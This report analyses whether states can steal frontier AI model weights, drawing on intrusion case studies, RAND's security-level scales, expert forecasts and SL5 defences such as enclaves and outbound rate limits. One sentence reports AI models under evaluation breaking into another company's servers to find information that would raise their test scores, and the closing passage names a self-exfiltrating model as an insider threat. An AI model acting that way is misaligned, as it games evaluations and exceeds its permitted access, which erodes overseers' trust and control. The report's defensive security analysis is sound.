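The intruders known as Midnight Blizzard, who worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got further. The US government also blamed the SVR for the SolarWinds operation. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that they had been taking information from a very small percentage of its staff's email accounts since late November, including those of senior leaders and security employees. In an amended filing to the US financial regulator, Microsoft (2024) added that the intruders had used what they found to gain, or try to gain, access to source code repositories and internal systems. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported that in March the company was still trying to evict them.

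The first disclosure, in January, described a theft of email. The second, about seven weeks later, described a wider compromise that had not ended, so a record of the loss made in January would have understated it. The case is also evidence against assuming that detection ends an intrusion, because Microsoft knew about the intruders for weeks without removing them. Walton had warned a decade earlier that attackers may entrench themselves once defenders start to respond.

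### Two intrusions that stopped short

Cloudflare runs a large network that delivers and protects websites. An intruder got in using credentials that attackers had stolen in October 2023 from Okta, the company that manages Cloudflare's logins. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of leaked credentials but skipped one access token and three service accounts, which its staff wrongly believed were unused. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas trace the whole intrusion to those four credentials in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*.

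The intruder got into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and store of source code. They opened 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories. The loss was greater than one would guess from those fractions, because the intruder chose material on remote access, password resets, backups and the management of the global network. Prince and his co-authors think the intruder wanted lasting and widespread access to that network.

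The intruder did not get it. They tried and failed to get into the build system, the release system and several others. They also tried a server in a Brazilian data centre that was not yet in use. A network rule that should have blocked the attempt was not in force, but the server still denied them access. Nine days after first trying the credentials, the intruder added an account to an administrators' group, and an automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later. The last known activity was the next morning.

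Cloudflare sells zero-trust products and credits them with limiting the damage, so it had a commercial reason to give this account. But it also disclosed its own mistake, and CrowdStrike, the outside firm it brought in, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. The case is decent evidence that containment can stop a capable intruder who has valid credentials.

Cloudflare could not tell whether the intruder had sent 76 downloaded repositories out of the company, so it treated them as stolen. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials. It also returned the Brazilian equipment to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong, and replaced it anyway. Cloudflare did all this while believing that the intruder's access had been limited, so its assumption of the worst was not a forecast.

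The OpenAI case is more relevant to model weights, but much less is known about it. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, two people familiar with the incident said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

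This fits RAND's view that know-how is harder to protect than weights. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI protected its weights well, because the hacker may never have tried to reach the model servers. The incident is also weak evidence of what a state could have done, since executives reportedly believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

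Dwell time is how long an attacker goes undetected after getting in. In the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers 2025 investigations by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases, it was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers plant on equipment where ordinary security software does not run, averaged 393 days.

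The overall median is a poor guide to the theft of weights because it includes many intrusions by criminals who want the victim to know. In ransomware cases, the attackers themselves told the victim 44% of the time. A state copying a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the espionage figure is more relevant.

It is also worrying, because a thief who could read the weights from the first day would need to send out only about 16 gigabytes a day to take two terabytes in 122 days. That is only twice what the defenders at CISA's federal agency missed in an afternoon.

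But dwell time does not measure how far an intruder got. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spies who stay on routers and similar devices and read the passwords and data that pass through, without moving deeper into the network. An intruder could spend a year there and never get near a model server. Another could reach the weights and copy them within hours, and detecting that intruder on the second day would be too late, despite the short dwell time.

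The sample is skewed as well. Like Kipling's average at Microsoft, the median leaves out intrusions that nobody has detected, which makes it too low. But an organisation that isolates an intruder within 20 minutes, like the water utility in CISA's exercise, seldom needs to hire Mandiant, and leaving out such cases makes the median too high. The published numbers are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

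Records of what happened are also lost during long intrusions. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so after a year-long intrusion investigators may be unable to determine how the attacker entered or identify everything the attacker accessed. Some attackers also delete logs. Mandiant warns that a victim without these logs may have to assume, and disclose, the worst case.

### The public record on stolen weights

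The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reported no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light by early December 2026. Some recent incidents are superficially similar.

The clearest proven loss of secrets from a leading AI developer involved an employee. A US jury found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about AI, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded the material from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account while preparing to run a technology company in China. The U.S. Department of Justice described some of it as technology relating to hardware infrastructure. As an employee, Ding did not need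 to gain a foothold in the network or move laterally through it. However, 2,000 pages is very little data compared with a model, and the published charges did not include taking weights.

In April 2026, members of an online forum gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and found the model with the help of details from a data breach at another company. They could query the model, but nothing suggests that they could copy it. Anthropic said there was no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

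TechCentral.ie reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would raise their test scores.

### Why the record gives no rate

The absence of a confirmed theft is some evidence that none has happened. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Suppose someone initially puts the probability of a past theft at 20%. If a theft would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, the absence of a confirmed case should lower the estimate to about 2%. If the chance was only 30%, the estimate should fall only to about 15%.

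The lower figure seems closer to the truth. In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the forum intrusion but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (Insurance Journal, 2024) covered the intrusion fifteen months later. By the same reasoning, a developer that had its weights stolen but no customer data might have stayed silent, though newer incident-reporting laws would now make that harder in some places.

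The developer might not know either. Mandiant found that only 52% of victims in its 2025 cases first discovered the evidence themselves. The rest heard from the attacker or an outsider, and outsiders would have little to notice if a state kept a stolen model to itself. Some developers may have overlooked this. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which had studied the leading labs for the US State Department, told The Washington Times (2024) about a lab security official who was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The story reached the newspaper third-hand, but if it is accurate, the official assumed that a thief would release a similar model. An intelligence service that wanted the model for its own operations would have no reason to release one.

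Victims' own accounts can err in either direction. Microsoft left a mistaken explanation of the key theft on its website for six months. Cloudflare counted 76 repositories as lost without knowing whether they were, and a company whose logs had expired might have to do the same with its model weights.

All five intruders in the table got in, but what they took ranged from a few files of source code to a key that opened mailboxes around the world. Knowing that somebody has entered a company is therefore not enough to say what they took. Nor can these cases be used to estimate how often companies keep their most important systems safe. The intruder apparently missed those systems in two of the five, but the cases are public because they were dramatic, because somebody leaked them, or because the victim thought the story reflected well on it. As far as anyone has reported, none of the five intruders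 was looking for model weights.

Estimating a success rate also requires a count of failed attempts, which companies rarely announce. If states had made five serious attempts to steal a frontier model's weights and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, the upper limit would be about 3%. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services knows whether the number of failed attempts is closer to five or 100, and the companies can count only the attempts they noticed.

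## Expert estimates of whether states can steal model weights

There are too few publicly known attempts to steal model weights to calculate a success rate, so any estimate of the probability of theft has to rest on judgement. Several people who know how states attack, or how AI companies defend themselves, have made a forecast or something close to one. Most use the terms of RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, even when they disagree with its conclusions.

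### RAND's scales of attack and defence

RAND ranks attacking operations by operational capacity (OC) and defences by security level (SL), each from 1 to 5. A system at SL3, for example, should stop operations up to OC3. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, summarises the resources behind each class of operation.

| Class | Typical attackers | Budget, up to | Time |
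|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Days |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Weeks |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | $1 million | Months |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups on standard operations | $10 million | A year |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | $1 billion | Years |

An OC5 operation might involve 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything published, using infrastructure the state has built over decades. RAND expects even the most capable states to run only a handful of these. The same states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, each with about 100 people. "A determined state" could refer to a state running either kind of operation. A company might be able to withstand an OC4 operation but still lose its weights to a state that makes stealing them one of its top priorities.

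No level guarantees complete protection. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. The more cautious wording for SL5 suggests that RAND was less sure of its top level than of the others.

### How RAND consulted the experts

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

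With the experts' help, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. These include exploiting a zero-day, bribing an employee, getting an agent hired, picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions and sending in soldiers. The vast majority have worked in real attacks on other targets. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND showed them its draft scores, collected their corrections and held workshops where they could debate. Most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND calls the final scores a "center of mass" of opinion because they are not strict averages.

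A high score does not mean that theft is likely, because the scores are more like estimates for single stages of an intrusion than for whole thefts. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker nearer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The scores also assume weaker defences than a leading AI developer probably has. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company at SL1, but to suppose that it had any particular defence an attack was aimed at.

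The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals, but much less about states. They disagreed most about the methods where states have the greatest advantage, such as spying, physical entry and tampering with suppliers. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation.

Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. This is a reason to take the pessimists seriously, since some of them may have seen evidence that others haven't, though outsiders can't check it.

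### Reaching SL5, in 2024 and since

"Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," RAND wrote in 2024. It also judged that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". Both statements are about the tools of the time. RAND also listed the measures that SL5 would need, leaving out any that depended on novel research, and said that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The list suggests that RAND did not think SL5 was impossible in principle.

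Estimates of the companies' security have barely changed since then. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025) gave a similar personal estimate in *Security*, adding that a few advanced companies might be starting on SL4. Participants in a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described in January 2026 thought that many labs' security was still closer to that of a university or a start-up. The reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 put two leading developers at roughly SL3 or just below it, though Anthropic disputed that account.

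The companies still strengthened their security. Anthropic's security team, for instance, grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops, so as attackers improve, a company has to improve too to stay at the same level.

RAND's scores for purely digital attacks described feasibility in 2024. Attackers have improved a great deal since then, and the scores are probably now too low for the weaker classes of attacker. RAND's scale measures capability by money and skilled people, but AI models have weakened the link between those resources and what an attacker can do. A typical successful run in the UK AI Security Institute's test cost $168, so an OC3 group with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 runs. However, that test had no active defenders, and a language model can't bribe an engineer in person or break into a building.

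Work on SL5 has also advanced, and there is now a 2026 standard for it. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In 2025, the group aimed to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. It was not yet known whether a company could still serve a model to customers at that level. Nothing public suggests that any developer has reached SL5.

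### Nevo's reasons for thinking defence very hard

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, calls security roughly a "weakest link" game, in which excellent protection against one kind of attack does nothing to stop another.

Defenders usually put several defences in a row, so that an attacker has to get through all of them. This works best against an attacker with only one or two zero-days, and Nevo thinks that a leading state may have 50 or 100, covering many of the products a company uses. Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, and Nevo says the government passes the reports to its own hackers. A capable state can also break into the channels that researchers elsewhere use to report flaws to manufacturers.

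States may even know kinds of attack that nobody outside government has thought of. Academic researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking ciphers, in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that its staff had known about it since the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the NSA. A defender who didn't know the method could have defended against it only by luck.

AI companies also have security problems specific to machine learning. Nevo describes the software and hardware used in the field as "shockingly insecure", partly because the industry is in a hurry. Outside experts rarely audit the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and the documentation for some widely used tools warns against using them in a secure environment.

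Insiders could also steal the weights. Nevo doubts that the head of an AI company could name 50 employees who are each at least 98% likely not to steal them. Even if 50 employees with full read access were each 98% likely not to steal the weights, and made their choices independently, the chance that at least one would steal them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

This result depends heavily on the 98%, which is a judgement about trust, not a measured rate. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American lab's most important secrets are compromised, roughly the proportion of spies among the top staff of the Manhattan Project. At that rate, the chance of a leak among 50 people is 22%. The result depends just as much on the number of people. Dean also assumes that around 1,000 employees at a leading company work with the weights. In a group that large, the risk would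 be about 63% even if each person had only a one-in-1,000 chance of stealing them. Nevo's calculation is a strong argument for letting very few people read the weights, but it doesn't specify a time period and can't be used as a forecast for any particular company.

Nevo thinks no system is perfectly safe but doesn't conclude that theft is unavoidable, because better security raises the resources an attacker needs and lowers the chance of success. Nevo rejects both extremes among RAND's experts, because known intrusions have shown that standard industry practice is not enough, and states have failed to get some secrets they wanted. Those failures are harder to verify than the intrusions, because a state that had secretly succeeded would not announce it.

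### What "state-proof" would mean

Disagreements about theft can depend heavily on how success is defined, as in an exchange below the forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*. One commenter, who favoured much stronger security, wrote that AI developers would need "state proof security (SL5)" by the time AI made research ten times faster. A sceptic with experience of what they called the formal security world replied that fully state-proof security was "not a thing".

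The proponent then defined "state-proof" to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort, for example one of the top three, would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The sceptic took this to mean one of the top three priorities of the entire Chinese state, alongside its own survival, and answered, "You're not going to get 80 percent two-year protection against that, period." The sceptic thought that no measures, including RAND's, would be enough, except not creating the model.

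The proponent quoted RAND's definition of OC5 and explained that "top three" referred to that year's cyberattacks. The sceptic apologised for the misreading but still did not think it reasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" from such an operation for two years. The sceptic also thought that RAND had left out several standard spying techniques, and that companies would never accept the isolation and supplier limits that SL5 requires.

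After the correction, the two disagreed less than they seemed to. The proponent would call a system state-proof even if it had a 10 to 20% chance of losing the weights within two years. The sceptic gave no probability of theft, and someone who put it at 30% could have made the same objection. If the risk stayed constant and each two-year period were independent, a system that the proponent called state-proof could have a 41 to 67% chance of losing its weights within ten years. A person could therefore believe that state-proof security is achievable and also expect a state to steal some model eventually.

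Other people use "SL5" for a different amount of protection. Dean defines the top level for weights as a 95% chance of withstanding an OC5 attempt to steal them in under two months. If a state made twelve independent attempts over two years, a system that barely met this standard would have about a 54% chance of withstanding them all, far below the proponent's 80%. Real attempts would be correlated, which would probably raise that figure, but the two definitions are not interchangeable.

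### Forecasts of theft

Ladish said that "unless something changes," states would be able to steal model weights, and that they had probably done so already. Ladish's main reasons were the gap between SL2 or SL3 and SL5, the complexity of AI companies' systems, and the record of Chinese espionage. China, for example, obtained many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from them to others. An AI company can keep its weights on far fewer machines than the F-35's builders needed for their designs, but it also depends on suppliers that it doesn't control.

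A theft might well have stayed secret, so the lack of a confirmed one is only slight evidence against Ladish's belief that one had already happened.

Dean's forecast is more specific. In its scenario, China steals the most advanced model of OpenBrain, a fictional leading American company, in early 2027, when the company's defences are at about SL3. The US government finds out within a month, and OpenBrain then needs about a year to reach SL5 with government help. The theft is one event in a single storyline, so Dean could have thought it the most plausible course of events without thinking it more likely than not. Dean also reports an anonymous poll at an AI security workshop, which found "strong consensus" that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Attendees of such workshops are well informed, but they are also more likely than most security professionals to think the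 problem is serious.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagrees with people he calls "security doomers", who think that protecting AI systems from sophisticated states is either impossible or not worth the harm to research. But in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he also predicts that companies' efforts will not be enough to stop such states from stealing the very powerful systems expected soon. He writes that companies are doing as much as they think they can, and that a company that accepted a 50% slowdown for security would fall behind its competitors.

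He is optimistic about what companies could do with better tools and shared costs. Like RAND, he notes that almost nobody needs to read the weights directly, and he thinks their size also makes them easier to guard. He points out that nobody has stolen and used a nuclear weapon, and that organisations routinely protect cryptographic keys worth billions of dollars.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. Soviet spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb, and weights are more like a design than a warhead, because a thief can copy them. Microsoft lost its signing key, though the key was a far smaller file than a set of model weights. The comparisons show that strong protection can last a long time, but not that it would last for weights.

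In May 2026 a small play-money prediction market gave a 41% chance that a major lab would announce before 2027 that a cyberattack had taken its weights. A commentary on Mantic, a forecasting site, put the chance at about 25%, because a theft would have to succeed and involve the weights, and the lab would have to choose to disclose it. With less than a month left, no lab has announced such a theft and probably none will, but that would be little evidence about whether a state had stolen weights secretly. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* included a question on whether anyone would steal or leak a frontier lab's weights before 2030, but only six people had answered it.

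| Source | Attacker | Asset | Period | Defences | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | A determined, capable state | Any internet-connected system | As of 2024 | Standard products and practices | Defence is not feasible |
| Ladish | States | Weights and other key secrets | No date | SL2 to SL3 | States will be able to steal them |
| Sceptic in the forum exchange | An OC5 operation | A file in use | Two years | Any | An 80% chance of protection is unrealistic |
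| Dean | China | The leading US model | Early 2027 | About SL3 | Theft succeeds in the scenario |
| Dean's workshop poll | A state | A frontier US model | Before 2030 | Not specified | Strong consensus that theft will happen |
| Brundage | Sophisticated states | Very powerful future systems | "Very soon" | What companies think they can afford | Not enough to prevent theft |
| Mantic | Any attacker | A major lab's weights | Before 2027 | Whatever the lab has | About 25% for a disclosed theft |

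These seven opinions are not independent. Ladish said that talking to RAND's authors had strongly influenced the talk, and Dean and both forum commenters used RAND's scale. Several of the forecasters also work on improving AI security, so they know the subject well but have a reason to stress the danger. Brundage was arguing against pessimism but still agreed that present efforts would not stop a sophisticated state, and that agreement is better evidence than the same statement from a pessimist.

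### Does anyone forecast theft from the doctrine itself?

These forecasts are based on the resources of states, the number of insiders and the weakness of current defences. None of them gives "assume breach" or "not if, but when" as a reason to expect the theft of weights, and explicit examples of that argument seem to be rare.

The nearest case is the sceptic's remark that "arguably fully anything-proof security is not a thing". The sceptic was objecting to the word "fully", which the proponent then deleted. The remark doesn't count against the 80 to 90% definition, which already allows for failure, and the sceptic went on to give other reasons. Nevo similarly said that "nothing will ever be perfectly safe", but warned in the same sentence against being "overly fatalistic". Ladish came closer to a general law in saying that advanced states "can compromise almost any target", but added that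 doing so is expensive and that states have to choose their targets.

RAND uses the rule to design defences. At SL3, it says, "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities", because they may be insiders or may have zero-days. RAND also defines SL3 as likely to stop insiders and criminal syndicates. So for the same system, it assumes that the attacker has got past some of the defences and predicts that the attacker will probably fail. RAND also requires zero trust from SL1 upwards, with requirements that become stricter up to SL4, so knowing that a company has adopted zero trust is not enough to tell which attackers the company can stop.

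The argument's third line, that a determined state will get the weights, therefore has serious supporters, but they mostly don't rely on the first two lines, so showing that "assume breach" is not a forecast does not refute them.

### Today's defences and possible defences

Most of these forecasts are conditional on defences staying roughly as they are. Ladish thought that companies were on course to lose their weights but, in the same talk, called the problem "one of the most tractable" in AI safety, because most of the necessary methods already exist. These statements are compatible because theft can be likely under current defences and still probably be preventable with better ones.

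Suppose a top-priority state effort has an 80% chance of stealing a company's weights within two years if the company keeps its present defences, and a 15% chance if it reaches SL5 first. The overall chance of theft is then 73.5% if the company has a 10% chance of reaching SL5 in time, and 21.5% if it has a 90% chance. Someone who thinks no defence could work would estimate 80% in both cases.

Two people who agree about how well each defence works can therefore make very different forecasts if they disagree about whether companies will pay for the better one. The forum sceptic was pessimistic about both. Brundage thinks that strong protection is possible but that companies can't afford it alone, so he wants governments to help fund it and companies to share what they learn. Evidence about costs and political will is relevant to whether companies will adopt strong protection, but not to whether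 SL5 would stop a state. A theft from a company at SL3 would confirm Ladish's forecast, but it wouldn't show whether SL5 works against states.

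## Protecting model weights from an intruder already inside

A company can change stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, but it can't take back copied weights. Engineers who apply "assume breach" to weights therefore have to stop the intruder before the copying is complete.

Model weights are easier to protect because the file is very large, can stay on a few servers and rarely needs to leave them. RAND's SL2, a fairly modest security level, already requires weights to be kept on servers and off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this rule alone eliminates whole categories of attack.

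### The SL5 draft standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public design of this kind. The SL5 Task Force dated this preliminary draft March 2026 and released it more widely in May. The group now aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and a prepared company should be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. It repeats each control's NIST text and then adds what SL5 requires. For example, NIST tells organisations to require two people's approval for certain commands but lets them choose which ones. The draft tells AI companies to concentrate on commands that involve the weights or the keys protecting them.

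Thiergart and colleagues start with the controls that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, new chips and staff vetting, and leave most ordinary controls for later versions. A chipmaker has to design a security feature into a chip before manufacturing it, whereas a company can install a software update in a day. A company can start on the slow controls without forecasting theft, because it could order the buildings now and decide in 2028 that it didn't need SL5.

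### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer may need copies of its weights for training, research, internal use, its public service and sometimes use on a customer's premises. Keeping only the copies it needs leaves fewer for an intruder to find, but the developer still has to trust the servers that hold them and the people who run those servers.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving access to model weights only to individuals who need it, and only for as long as they need it. A dedicated team would monitor how each person uses that access, looking for anomalies and for permissions to remove. Researchers would do most of their work through interfaces that run the model without letting them copy it. A thief could then not get the weights through most employees, but the company must still trust those who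 keep full access and the system that grants it.

Two-person approval reduces the trust placed in any one employee. Splitting a cryptographic key can enforce it, so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, the chance that at least one would steal the weights was 64%. If a theft needs two willing people, the chance that the 50 include at least two is 26%. With ten employees, it is 1.6%.

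These figures hold only if the employees decide independently. A state that has recruited one of them may then recruit a second, and an intruder who controls both approvers' computers may not need either person's consent.

### Isolated networks

The draft puts all SL5 work on a network with no outside connections. That network contains smaller ones, called Weight Enclaves, for the machines that need to read the weights. Only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in the enclaves, so researchers can't try out new code there on the spot. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights, including ones that AI models design, run elsewhere on the SL5 network.

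An attacker who had taken over the recruiter's laptop from the earlier examples would have no network route to the weights. They would have to get in through something the company brings inside, such as software, hardware, training data or a person. The draft requires the company to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it for material meant to corrupt or manipulate an AI model. But according to the draft, nobody can yet reliably detect such material when it comes from a sophisticated attacker.

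The design also gives the public no access to anything on the SL5 network, so a model that serves millions of customers would need a different arrangement. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, which they expect to become more valuable than selling access to the model.

### Encrypting the weights while a chip uses them

A company can easily encrypt weights on a disk or on their way between machines. The difficulty is that a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server might then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. In the version that the SL5 draft asks for, it works roughly as follows:

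1. The AI chip proves its identity and shows what software it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built into it.
2. The company's systems check this proof before they send the chip anything sensitive.
3. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip blocks the rest of the server from reading the relevant memory, and only then decrypts them.
4. The chip encrypts its results again before the server can read that memory.

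An intruder with full control of the server would then see only encrypted data. The company has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the manufacturer's keys and every program it has approved to run on the chip.

Chips on sale do not yet meet the draft's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on a protected area of the server's main processor, so the AI chip can't protect its memory alone. Manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks. An intruder might also get data out by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. The draft suggests having the chip check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code verified as a whole, but leaves open whether either will work for ordinary training and research.

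Shah and colleagues think encrypted processing is easier to adopt for answering queries than for training, where it requires bigger changes to the infrastructure and makes faults harder to find. Purely mathematical methods of computing on encrypted data would not need special hardware, but they remain too inefficient for large language models.

*AI Security Priorities* argues that even in the best current systems, an attacker who compromised any one of dozens of components could expose the weights. The paper proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model. It would have no operating system and accept only a few kinds of request. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance that can withstand a top state would take 18 months to four years. The complete device is probably several years from production.

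### Limiting how much data can leave

The remaining measure works even if the intruder can read the weights. Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave limits how fast data can leave, and no software inside can raise that limit. Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit to prevent theft even if the other measures fail and nobody notices the attempt.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. The time needed to send them out is their size divided by the transfer rate. The last column of the table shows how much an intruder could send in 122 days, the median time that espionage intrusions go undetected, according to Mandiant.

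| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 TB | Sent in 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | More than 1,000 copies |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | About 10 copies |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | About a tenth of one copy |

A lower limit on transfer speed gives defenders more time to find the intruder. At 100 megabytes per second, they would have to respond within three hours. The water utility in CISA's exercise could have done that, but most organisations probably could not. The company would need a limit below about 95 kilobytes per second to make the transfer last longer than 122 days, and about 29 kilobytes per second to outlast the 393-day average for the BRICKSTORM backdoor.

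The intruder also has to share the connection with the company's own traffic. If legitimate results take up nine-tenths of a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, the theft takes about 32 years, and an intruder who crowds out those results is likely to attract attention. But if several enclaves hold the same model, each with its own limit, an intruder in all of them could finish sooner by taking a different part of the file from each. Attackers may also be able to compress the weights substantially before sending them, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, so the margin is smaller than the table suggests.

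An outbound limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. That is plausible for an internal research model, especially if the company removes the model's intermediate reasoning and summarises results inside the enclave, as the draft suggests. The condition is much harder to meet for a popular service. If ten million customers each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, about 5,000 words, the service sends out a terabyte every 3.3 days. The company can't set the limit below that without turning customers away, so it would need another way to tell real answers from stolen data.

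The draft leaves each company to choose its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The company must also make sure that the limited connection is the only way out, because someone could carry weights out on a one-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket.

### What companies have in place

Designs for protecting weights are more advanced than the protection companies have. Shah and colleagues describe measures that a developer can adopt, but do not report that Google DeepMind has adopted them. *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, says that OpenAI and Microsoft are still working to bring confidential computing to the systems that answer customers' queries, as are Anthropic and Amazon. It also says that developers' safety policies require stronger controls, possibly including confidential computing, once a model passes a certain level of capability.

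Security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI, reported in December 2026, suggest that the companies' present defences would not reliably stop a state. Anthropic disputes this account. Faisal explains that the scale used in the reviews covers every route to the weights, physical as well as digital. Faisal and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) both place the two companies at or just below SL3, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) places them below it.

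By Nevo's "weakest link" reasoning, a company that strictly limits outbound data but vets its staff poorly could still get a low rating. The reported ratings are therefore better evidence that a state could find at least one route to the weights than that every route would work.

### Research ideas are harder to contain

The measures above give much less protection to what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Some important insights are short enough to explain in a conversation or fit on a page of notes, and an outbound limit of 10 kilobytes per second would not delay the theft of a page. Participants in RAND's 2025 workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design most modern language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

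Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker might obtain such insights. Their experts considered human methods, such as getting an employee to talk, highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The main defence is to divide the research into compartments, so that no employee knows all of it. At the top level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff could not work on the protected research from home, would face limits on travel, and might live on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules would interfere with their work far more than keeping one file on a guarded server would.

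A thief can run stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve many later models, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train them. A well-equipped state might therefore prefer the insights, while one with few chips would gain more from a finished model. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, so the two assets are not fully separate.

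A company that protected its weights perfectly could still lose much of its lead in these ways. Others could also copy its models' capabilities through its public service. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens of output from American models for distillation. Line 3 of the argument, that a determined state will get the weights, is therefore narrower than the claim that such a state will catch up.

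### Insiders, suppliers and physical access

Somebody has to maintain the enclaves, approve the software and hold the keys. The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Candidates would fill in a form modelled on the one for US government security clearances.

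However, a company, unlike a government, may use only sources lawfully open to private employers. Ordinary commercial checks can't tell whether someone is vulnerable to blackmail or has worrying contacts with a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government vetting, but they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specifically for that case.

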